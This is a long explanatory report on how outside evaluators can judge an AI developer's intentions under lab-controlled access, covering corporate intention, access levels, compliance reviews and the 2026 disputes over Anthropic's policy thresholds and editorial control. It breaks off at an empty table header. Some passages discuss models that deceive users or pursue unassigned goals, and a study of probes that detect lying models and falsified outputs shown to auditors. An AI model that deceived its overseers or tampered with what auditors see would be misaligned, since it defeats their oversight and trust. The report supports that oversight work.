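# Third-party evaluation of AI developers' intentions under lab-controlled access

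## What it means to judge a developer's intentions from outside

Third-party evaluation of AI developers' intentions is an attempt by outsiders to find out what an AI company is trying to do and whether it will do what it has promised. A "developer" or "lab" here is a company that builds large general-purpose AI models. A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that assesses its models, practices or decisions. Much of what an evaluator would want to see is confidential, so the work usually depends on lab-controlled access, in which the developer decides which non-public information the evaluator sees, when, and for how long.

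Suppose a developer has published a policy of testing each new model for dangerous abilities and holding the model back if the tests go badly. The next year, it finishes a model that would earn a great deal of money, and the tests go badly. An insurer, a regulator or a large customer might want to know whether the developer would hold that model back, but if they ask the company, it will say that it would.

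### Goals, decisions, reasons and dispositions

The word "intention" covers several things here, and they can come apart:

- A goal is something the company wants. This developer may want to avoid a catastrophe, and also to raise its revenue and release before its rivals.
- A decision settles what the company will do. Adopting the policy was a decision, and a vote next year to release the model anyway would be another.
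- The reason for a decision is whatever moved the people who took it. A board might adopt a safety policy because it fears its own models, or because a customer insisted.
- A disposition is how the company would act in circumstances that have not yet come up, whether or not anyone there has thought about them.

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the standard account of how wanting to do something differs from having decided to do it. His *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) treats intentions as parts of plans, a view he developed at book length in Bratman (1987). Plans can coordinate what a person does over time only if the person could, given what he or she believes, carry them all out together. Desires do not have to be consistent in this way. Someone who knows there is only time today to play basketball or finish a paper can rationally want to do both, but it would be a mistake to intend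 to do both.

The same test is useful on a company. A developer can consistently want both safety and revenue. But suppose it has adopted a policy of holding back a model if tests show it is dangerous, and has also signed contracts to deliver that model on a fixed date whatever the tests show. Either the policy is not really part of its plans, or it does not expect the tests to go badly. An evaluator who finds the contracts learns something about the developer's intentions that a statement of company values would not reveal.

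Preparation for an outcome is weaker evidence of intention than it looks. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. The player knows this, but each shot is difficult and hitting either target wins a reward, so it makes sense to try for both. The player cannot rationally intend to hit both, yet if one shot lands through skill, the player has hit that target intentionally. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it, as long as the person intended something. A developer that books advertising for a launch while its safety staff draft the case for delay may be in the player's position. The advertising shows that the developer is trying for a launch, but not that it has settled on one.

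Conditional promises are also hard to judge from outside. Bratman counts a conditional intention as realised whenever the condition does not arise. On that convention, a developer that intends to hold back models that fail their tests realises that intention each time a model passes. This can continue for years without anyone learning whether the developer would accept the losses from holding back a model, and if the developer designs the tests itself, it has some control over whether any model fails.

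The insurer mostly wants to know how the company is disposed to act in the future. The existing decision is evidence of this, but the people who made it may leave and the money at stake may grow. Reasons matter largely because they help predict what the company will do. For example, a board that adopted its policy to please one customer may well drop it when that customer leaves.

### How a company can intend anything

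Judging a developer's intentions assumes that a company can have intentions, which philosophers dispute. In 1979, Peter French located a company's intentions in its "corporate internal decision structure", which consists of the company's basic policies and an organisation chart that fixes everyone's role. *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (Strudler, 2023) explains that, on French's view, an employee's act is the company's own intentional act when it carries out company policy and follows company procedure. So if the developer's rules give a release committee the final say, and the committee votes under those rules to delay a release, the company has intentionally delayed it.

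French's test appeals to evaluators because they can ask to see a company's charts and policies. But Strudler objects that anyone can draw up a chart. He imagines writing one that names himself, his reader and Boris Johnson as members of an organisation and permits him to commit crimes. The document would not make the other two party to anything he then did. A published safety policy could be just as empty. If French's test were a complete definition, a release that broke the safety policy would also not count as the company's act, so no company could ever break its own rules.

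A different argument starts from voting. List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, hold that there really are group agents over and above the individuals who compose them. Pettit supports this with the discursive dilemma, a puzzle about how groups combine judgments. Suppose that three directors agree to hold a model back if, and only if, it is dangerous and its safeguards are weak. They judge as follows:

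| | Is it dangerous? | Are the safeguards weak? | Hold it back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two factual questions and bases its decision on the results, the company holds the model back, but if the board votes directly on whether to release the model, the company releases it, because two of the three directors are in favor. The company's position therefore depends on the board's voting procedure as well as on the directors' views, and an evaluator who interviewed each director and tallied their answers could get it wrong.

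Bratman's account of institutions requires less than a group mind. His earlier book, *Shared Agency*, covered only small groups of adults in which nobody has authority over anybody else, which rules out companies. Bratman (2021), in *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, adds rules of procedure and treats an institution's intentions as the outputs of those rules. Roth (2023), reviewing Bratman's *Shared and Institutional Agency*, explains that such an output counts as an intention because it leads people to find the means and stops them from pursuing conflicting goals, much as an intention does within one person. Most employees need not share the intention, and some follow the rules only because their pay depends on it.

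Roth doubts that a state of a company must be an intention just because it works like one. A person's intention comes with beliefs and other attitudes that make sense of it, and a company has few or no such attitudes of its own. Bratman answers that the attitudes exist, spread among the people who take part. He accepts that, as a result, those people may have incompatible reasons and the institution may prefer to take no position on why it is acting.

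The question of whether a developer decided to delay a model usually has an answer, but the question of why may have no single answer, even for an evaluator who has read every document. For example, the safety staff may have feared misuse, the finance staff may have wanted to save computing power, and the chief executive may have needed both groups to agree.

### The sceptical reply

The obvious objection to judging a developer's intentions is that a company is many people who want different things. Political theorists have had this argument about legislatures. The New Rambler's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* quotes the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's remark that Congress is a "they", not an "it", and sides with the legal scholar Richard Ekins, who replies that adding up members' intentions is the wrong approach. Companies are arguably an easier case because they authorize particular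 officers to decide for them.

Strudler's scepticism is harder to answer because he grants that groups can have intentions and denies only that such a group is ever the whole company. His main case is Volkswagen, where engineers directed by managers built devices that detected an emissions test and made diesel cars look cleaner than they were. The great majority of Volkswagen's employees did other work, such as fitting windshields or serving food, and knew nothing about it. He compares them with the captive crew of a ship seized by three pirates. When the pirates turn the ship south, the people scrubbing the deck have not turned it. If "Volkswagen" means only its managers, then blaming Volkswagen as well as the managers adds nothing. On his view, a group with intentions in a large company consists of some managers and the people they knowingly enlist, and there are quite possibly several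 such groups with different projects.

This seems right as far as it goes, but it is a weaker objection to evaluation than to criminal law, which is Strudler's target. An insurer who wants to know whether a model will remain unreleased needs to know who can release it and what those people would do, whether or not the cafeteria staff are part of the agent. "The developer's intention" can therefore mean what the company, or the people who decide for it, aims at or has committed itself to, as distinct from what happens as a result. The Volkswagen case is also a warning about method, because an evaluator who had interviewed employees at random would have heard sincere denials from nearly all of them.

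### The developer's intentions and the model's

Researchers also speak of the intentions of AI models, and they test whether a model will deceive its users or work towards a goal that nobody gave it. A model's intentions are easy to confuse with its developer's because the same organisations often study both. A model may lie in a test even though its developer did not want it to, because training often produces behaviour that the developer did not choose and would want to remove. A company that hides things from regulators can also sell an honest model. A model's behaviour is evidence of the developer's intentions only where it reflects the developer's choice, for instance if the developer rewarded the behaviour in training, or knew about it and released the model anyway.

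### Who evaluates, and what they can see

Several kinds of organisation do this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what models can do without human help. Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden goals in models, and SecureBio tests whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments have their own bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commercial firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan sell security testing. These organisations are best known for testing models, which is a different skill from working out why a developer's board voted as it did.

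Access comes in four basic kinds. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model itself, including the numerical weights that training produced and the calculations inside it as it runs. Organisational access covers the company's internal documents, records of decisions and staff.

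Organisational access matters most for judging a developer's intentions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine a developer's safety decision-making as well as its products, with access that includes governance records and staff interviews.

METR's early history shows how much outside evaluation depends on the terms of access. According to TIME, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing tests of AI models. She founded the group as ARC Evals, within the Alignment Research Center, and it became METR in December 2023. By then it had worked with OpenAI on GPT-4 and with Anthropic on Claude, and some people saw it as the industry's auditor.

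METR published a statement to correct the impression that it had audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that had provided no meaningful oversight. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would affect a decision to release.

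The access had also been too limited. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which METR quoted, the evaluators saw several early versions of the model but not the final one, and could not fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks). Both gaps were serious, because the released version had improvements relevant to the abilities under test, and because METR's method, as TIME describes it, was to give a model every advantage, including further training, so that a failure would be informative. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require testing the final model and letting the evaluators do their own fine-tuning.

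Under those terms, a question about OpenAI's motives would have been even harder to answer than one about what a model could do. Nothing in METR's account suggests that it could see how OpenAI decided to release the model. The confidentiality terms also meant that if an evaluator stayed silent, outsiders could not have known whether it had found nothing alarming or was not free to report what it had found.

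Developers have since given some evaluators more access, but they still have much influence over its terms. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that non-public access typically came through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by the confidence each can support. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the top grade, which they did not yet consider feasible.

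## Turning a question about intent into claims that can be checked

An evaluator cannot look up whether a company means what it says. But a company that means it will usually leave different records from one that does not, and the evaluator can ask about those. For the developer that has promised to hold back any model that fails its safety tests, the questions would include:

- What did the company promise? The evaluator needs the exact wording, the dates on which it applied and the names of the people who could change it. "We will hold the model back" commits a company to more than "we aim to".
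- What did it decide? Votes, sign-offs and rejected options are better evidence of this than announcements.
- Who knew what, and when? Test results reach each decision-maker on some date, which the evaluator can compare with the date of the vote and of any public statement.
- What did it spend? A company that promises new safeguards and assigns nobody to build them probably does not expect to need them.
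- What happened when the promise became costly? If that has not happened yet, a record of keeping the promise shows little.

A useful claim names a person or body, a date, and a record that could show the claim to be false. "The leadership takes safety seriously" has none of these. It could be replaced with "The release committee had the failed test results before it voted on 3 March", which an evaluator with access to the committee's email could check in an afternoon.

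### What compliance reviews cover

The nearest existing procedure is the third-party compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework (the document explaining how it will manage catastrophic risks). In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks in May 2025. Two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning reviews.

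A reviewer can use organisation charts, published policies, internal reports, staff interviews, and technical material such as code and monitoring systems. The simplest method is to compare this evidence with the framework as written. A more thorough reviewer first translates the framework into either a list of controls that can be marked as in place or not, or a set of processes that should reach a target level of maturity.

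Questions about intent can be hard to turn into checkable claims because many commitments are vague. Homewood and colleagues cite a clause in which Anthropic wrote that it "may" ask outside experts for input before making final decisions. The company complies with that clause whether or not it asks anyone. They suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments that name the conditions under which the company will consult experts. If a commitment is too vague to test, the reviewer can report that compliance cannot be determined.

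Homewood and colleagues separate compliance with a framework from adequacy, meaning whether the framework would control the risks if everyone followed it. Neither kind of review establishes motive. A reviewer can find that a developer breached the framework by skipping a required test, but the cause could be an overworked team, a misread clause or an order from the chief executive. A developer can also pass a compliance review by rewriting a rule the day before it would have broken the rule.

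Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will commission an outside review about once a year, covering its main procedural commitments but not "substantive outcomes". The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A reviewer could confirm that they all followed this process without learning why any of them wanted a change.

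Employees are the natural people to ask about a company's reasons. Homewood and colleagues note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management, but may also hold back because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. If a review shows that the company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly, someone suing the company could also use it to argue negligence. The company's lawyers therefore have good reason to keep the review from covering who knew what, which is the question that matters most for judging intent.

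### Five rival explanations

Suppose that the evaluator has established that a developer dropped or weakened a commitment. There are at least five explanations to consider each time:

- Deliberate evasion: the people in charge wanted to escape the cost of the commitment and gave some other reason in public.
- Honest revision: they came to believe that the commitment was mistaken, and would have changed it even if keeping it had cost nothing.
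- Negligence: they did not take the care that would have shown them what they were giving up.
- Ignorance: they lacked some important fact, and reasonable care would not have revealed it.
- Internal disagreement: different people wanted different things, and the result was a compromise or a victory for one group.

The method of competing hypotheses is a way to choose among explanations like these. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer thought that analysts tend to pick the likeliest explanation and collect evidence for it, without noticing that the same evidence fits other explanations just as well. In his method, the analyst first lists all the hypotheses and puts them in a table with the evidence, then assesses how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help the analyst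 choose between them, however striking it is. The analyst tries to refute hypotheses and prefers the one with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

A public explanation for a changed policy often doesn't help evaluators tell an honest company from an evasive one, because both would publish a sensible reason. An internal email from before the change is much more useful, since its author had less reason to write it for outsiders.

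Heuer treated deception as a special case. A competent deceiver leaves little evidence, so an analyst should not reject deception just because there is no sign of it, at least until someone has searched properly. But a developer that controls the evaluator's access can prevent a proper search. The rule can also be unfair to an innocent company, which can never disprove deception if a lack of evidence never counts against the hypothesis. The evaluator can guard against this by writing down in advance which records would count against evasion, and then asking for them.

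A recent failure at Anthropic shows why negligence and ignorance belong on the list. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off the company's biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 outside contractors for eleven months. The setting also switched off logging, so nobody could find the unfiltered traffic without going back to the raw transcripts. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, Anthropic published a report rating the risk from its models as very low. It has since said that the report left out the contractor platforms and that the rating should have been "low".

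The February rating was wrong, and several of the five explanations could account for that. If no one had connected the setting with the filters or had reason to look, it was ignorance. If an engineer had reported the problem and the people writing the report never asked, it was probably negligence. If they knew and published anyway, it was deception. Anthropic's later disclosure counts somewhat against deception, but it is weak evidence of how careful the company had been.

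### Pressure, opportunity and rationalisation

Financial auditors look for deception too, and they often start from the fraud triangle. It derives from the criminologist Donald Cressey's interviews with imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953). He found that they had a money problem they felt unable to share, saw that they could solve it by abusing a position of trust, and had a way of describing the act that let them still see themselves as honest. Auditors call these three conditions pressure, opportunity and rationalisation.

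Pressure, opportunity and rationalisation are all easy to find at an AI developer. A rival's launch or a coming funding round creates pressure. Opportunity exists wherever the same executives write the safety rules, run the tests and interpret the results. A ready rationalisation is that a less careful company will build the model anyway.

The fraud triangle's three conditions, pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, are too easy to find. Cressey interviewed only people whom courts had convicted, so his interviews could not show how many people face the same conditions and stay honest. If every leading developer has the pressure and the opportunity, evaluators cannot use the triangle to tell which ones are honest. Rationalisation is even harder to use as evidence, because evaluators cannot observe it directly (a limit recognised in US auditing standards) and because a developer's justification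 may be both sincere and correct. For example, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. A developer might use that argument as an excuse or believe it after thinking hard about competition.

The triangle is more useful for deciding where to look. An evaluator with time to examine only four decisions could choose two that the company made just before major launches and two from quiet periods, then compare how the company treated unwelcome test results.

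### How the law grades states of mind

Criminal law has its own vocabulary for how blameworthy a mental state is. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states have drawn on, has four grades. Suppose that a developer tells customers that its safety filters cover all of a model's traffic, and this is false:

| Grade | What was in the mind of the person who made the statement |
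| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Wanted customers to believe something false |
| Knowledge | Did not particularly want to mislead anyone, but was practically certain that the statement would |
| Recklessness | Was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the statement was false, and made it anyway |
| Negligence | Was not aware of that risk, but should have been |

Recklessness is a useful addition to the five explanations because it falls between evasion and negligence. Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact is true also counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is not. An executive who suspects that the filters are off therefore can't avoid this rule by leaving the engineers' report unopened.

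California has applied something like this to AI developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, prohibits a company that trains models with more than 10^26 computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how it manages that risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework.

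The state does not have to show that the developer meant to mislead anyone. The exception for good-faith statements applies only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances, so it seems not to cover an executive who sincerely repeated a claim that no careful person would have believed. On this reading the standard is close to negligence, and evidence of what the company could easily have found out matters as much as evidence of what it wanted.

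According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI objects that the law has no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments. Illinois goes further and will require yearly independent audits of large developers' compliance from 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

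SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. An evaluator can compare this unverified justification with documents written when the decision was made. However, Anthropic handles SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a change to the policy does not necessarily trigger this requirement.

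### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's policy defines thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. The changes appear, at least from outside the company, to have made two thresholds harder to cross.

One of them concerns help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since 26 May, the wording has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could do without one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that the new wording would better track the threat it was concerned about. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry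 in a database of company terms, records that Anthropic described the change as a clarification.

Two weeks later, Anthropic published its assessment of a new model, Mythos 5. It judged that the model did not cross the weapons threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is very close to the old wording. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version.

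The other threshold concerns models that automate AI research. The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress, and in April Anthropic specified the overall rate, which is probably harder to double. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend might continue.

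Anthropic gave two slightly different accounts of the April edit. On its policy page, it said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" to reflect its underlying intent. An evaluator could check that intent, because drafts and messages from before February should show which meaning the authors had in mind.

The evaluator should also work out what Anthropic would have had to do if each threshold had been crossed. Under version 3.4, crossing the weapons threshold obliges Anthropic to extend its existing level of protection to more uses and to share its threat analysis with policymakers, but not to stop anything. The research threshold has larger consequences because it defines the "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it promises to delay development of these models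 until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The financial motive for evasion therefore looks stronger for the research threshold, although the timing is more suspicious for the weapons threshold. An evaluator would need to confirm which duties applied on the date of each change.

Critics were already suspicious by then. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the February rewrite as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A post titled *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required by their RSP* argued that the company had missed a publication deadline set by the February version. The May revision also changed the rules for reporting the risks of individual models between regular reports. Similarly, in 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round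 of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the February rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but it noted that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting and raised the concern that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse. Karnofsky's advice seems right for deciding whether the new policy is good. It is less useful to the insurer, who wants to know whether the company will keep its next commitment through the next launch. The motive for the change matters to the insurer even if the change was an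 improvement.

The timing of the weapons change does not settle much. Evasion would explain why it came just before a borderline model. But testing a borderline model is also when people tend to discover that a definition is unclear, so honest revision predicts much the same timing. The records that could separate the explanations are internal ones, such as dated drafts of the new wording, the papers that went to the board, and the dates on which Mythos 5's early results reached the people who drafted or approved it. Leaving aside how much numerical weight each finding deserves, the five explanations predict different things about these records:

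| Explanation | What the internal record would show | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate evasion | Decision-makers expected Mythos 5 to cross the old threshold. Messages link the new wording to avoiding that result, and the published reason first appears after the decision. | Drafts with the same wording from before anyone had relevant results |
| Honest revision | Biologists or policy staff had objected to the old wording earlier. The authors discussed which threats mattered and would have accepted a wording that caught more models. | Nobody had a problem with the old wording until a model came close to it |
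| Negligence | The results were available, but the authors never checked how the change would affect models under development. The board papers do not mention it. | A written analysis of how Mythos 5 would fare under both wordings |
| Ignorance | The relevant results did not exist, or had not reached anyone involved in the change, by 26 May. | Early results in the inbox of someone who drafted or approved the wording |
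| Internal disagreement | There are rival drafts and written dissents, and the people who approved the change gave different reasons for it. | The same reason in separate notes that people wrote at the time |

More than one row can be true. A biologist might have proposed the new wording in March because the old one was unclear, and an executive might have approved it in May because it suited the launch. Senior people at Anthropic appear to disagree about such things. The Next Web reports that a separate decision, to raise the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models, was "genuinely contested" inside the company. If the record showed both the biologist's and the executive's reasons, the evaluator would have to report both and then ask which person will have more say over the next change.

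## Agreeing the terms of access and publication

Anthropic holds the drafts and emails that could explain its May revision, and an outside evaluator will see them only if the company agrees. The contract that the two sides sign before the work begins therefore heavily affects what the evaluator can conclude about intent. The developer usually has the stronger position in negotiating that contract, because it can still sell its model without an agreement.

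### What the contract has to settle

Most of the terms look administrative, but a badly drawn one can put the answer out of reach:

- Scope: the questions, dates, systems and people that the evaluator may examine. An agreement to review "current safeguards" would exclude last spring's messages about how to word a threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. This is especially useful for questions of intent, since an evaluator seldom knows at the start who took part in a decision.
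- Systems: which models the evaluator can test. These should include models that the company uses only internally, and the version whose test results the decision-makers had in front of them.
- Documents: which records the evaluator can read. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For judging motive, the existing materials are usually the most useful of the three.
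- Staff: whom the evaluator can question, and who else is in the room.
- Duration: Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is short for testing a model, and shorter still for reading a year of committee email.
- Computing power: enough for the evaluator to run its own tests. It may also need to run an AI model over several hundred thousand messages without taking them off the company's systems.
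- Publication and redaction: whether the evaluator needs approval to publish, what the company can remove, and whether readers will know that it removed something.
- Refusal: what happens when the company declines a request.

Contracts are most likely to neglect the last item. A simple rule would be that the company gives its reason in writing and the evaluator may publish the fact that it asked. METR has made a similar commitment. In a statement in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, it said its report on Anthropic would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". The contract should also cover what happens if the company withdraws altogether, as any participant could have done in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

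Developers have good reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Evaluators are also targets for theft. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, although it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

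Other industries handle these risks with measures such as accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms, and logs of every file a visitor opens. Most of these would hardly hinder an evaluator of intent, but the logs would show the company which decisions the evaluator finds suspicious. The evaluator could ask that only the company's security staff see the logs.

### How much access is enough

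There are now several scales for describing access. The most detailed comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They separate access to the model from information about it (such as training data, internal test results and details of safeguards) and from the time available, which ranges from nothing before release to more than 20 business days. They then define three levels:

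| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in abilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

In these levels, access to the model and information about it increase together, but an evaluator of intent needs them in different proportions. For example, to find out whether a release committee had seen the failed tests, the evaluator needs the results, their dates and a list of who received them, and may never need to look inside the model. A developer could offer AL3 information with AL1 model access, which would protect its most valuable secrets and still let the evaluator answer the question.

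In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied whether an auditor can make up for poor access with other resources. They simulated auditors using probes, small neural networks trained to do an audit task. They varied how deeply each probe could access a model, how many queries it could use, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had for analysing the answers.

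If *r* is one combination of these three resources, *P(r)* is the best score that any of their probe designs achieved with it. All the combinations with the same score form a level curve. If a curve contains one combination with deep access and few queries, and another with shallow access and many queries, then an auditor can trade access for queries and do equally well. They ran the procedure on three tasks:

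- Fairness: the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). The number of queries and the size of the probe mattered more than access.
- Manipulation: the developer sometimes reported a model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The probe had to spot the false reports, using 1,500 small classifiers. Access was decisive here.
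- Lying: the probe judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. It was crucial to see one hidden layer (a stage of the model's internal calculations), while more queries and a larger probe helped modestly. When the probe met kinds of lies that it had not trained on, deeper access did not always help.

The manipulation task is the most relevant to a developer's intentions because the developer is the one cheating. It suggests that if an evaluator suspects a company of tampering with the answers, permission to send more queries is a poor substitute for access to the model's internals.

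The result comes from small models under laboratory conditions, though. The researchers trained the probes on examples they had already labelled as honest or manipulated, which a real auditor would not have. A developer willing to falsify answers might also falsify the internal readings if the auditor gets them through a connection the developer controls.

Goyal and colleagues say that their procedure could also cover documentation and logs, but they tested it only on the three resources. Records of decisions probably have no good substitutes. If a company withholds the minutes of a meeting, for example, evaluators cannot replace them by interviewing many people who were not there.

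### What each assurance level can rule out

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, are easy to confuse with AL1 to AL3, but they grade something else. The access levels describe what a developer lets an evaluator see, and the assurance levels describe how much confidence the resulting audit deserves. For a developer that may be hiding something, the assurance levels imply roughly the following:

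| Level | What the auditor has to work with | Status in January 2026 | What it means for concealment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, usually about one system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline | Testing may expose a false claim about that system. The auditor would probably miss a document that the company left out. |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The auditor can compare statements with records, and may find contradictions. A careful deception could survive. |
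| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible | Concealment would be harder, but the auditor still could not rule it out. |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's account without trusting it | Not yet feasible | The auditor could rule out deception large enough to matter. |

In practice, anyone who audits a company today has to assume that it is not actively deceiving them. This is tolerable for many purposes. A customer who wants to know whether a safety filter works, for example, can often rely on a company that is honest but careless. But an evaluator of intent is often trying to find out whether the company is honest, and so would be assuming part of the answer.

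Audits at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can still catch a company that is evasive and disorganised, or one in which some staff want the truth to come out. If an evaluator finds no deception at these levels, it should report that it found none in the material it saw, and that a determined company could have hidden some. The contract should guarantee the evaluator's right to include this statement, because the developer's communications staff will want to remove it later.

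Brundage and colleagues also think that audit findings should state the conditions under which they hold, and should lapse when those conditions change. For a finding about intent, one condition might be that the same people still control releases. The contract should then require the company to tell the evaluator when those people leave.

### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in which evaluators set out their minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

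In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two unnamed people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report published by The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Proposed remedies included having lab employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

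Either remedy would make it harder to judge a company's intentions. Employees are unlikely to criticise their bosses in front of a colleague. An evaluator confined to one company would struggle to tell whether that company's behaviour was unusual or what every developer does before a launch.

Both companies disputed the account in part. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. According to Anthropic, evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

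These replies are compatible with much of what the unnamed people said. A company may have no right to approve a report but still have the right to remove confidential information from it, and nearly everything an evaluator learns from internal records is confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which comes close to a veto over a report about motives.

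The gap between the public pledge and the private demands may have explanations other than bad faith. Amodei may have meant what he said while Anthropic's lawyers opened the negotiation, as lawyers do, by asking for everything. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's position had evolved by 8 October, before the story came out. This is consistent with Amodei overruling the lawyers or with the company having learned that the story was coming.

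The evaluator is unusually well placed to investigate this question because it has its own copies of the contract drafts, which show what the company asked for and when it dropped those requests. It can use the drafts only if it has not agreed to keep the negotiations secret, so it should settle whether they are confidential before discussing anything else.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how models are built and deployed, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. Such access would suit an investigation of a developer's intentions very well, but Anthropic added that no standards yet existed for what these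 evaluators should see or how they should report it.

It gave a partial answer on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", and said that the company wanted to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The company is developing three tiers:

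| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
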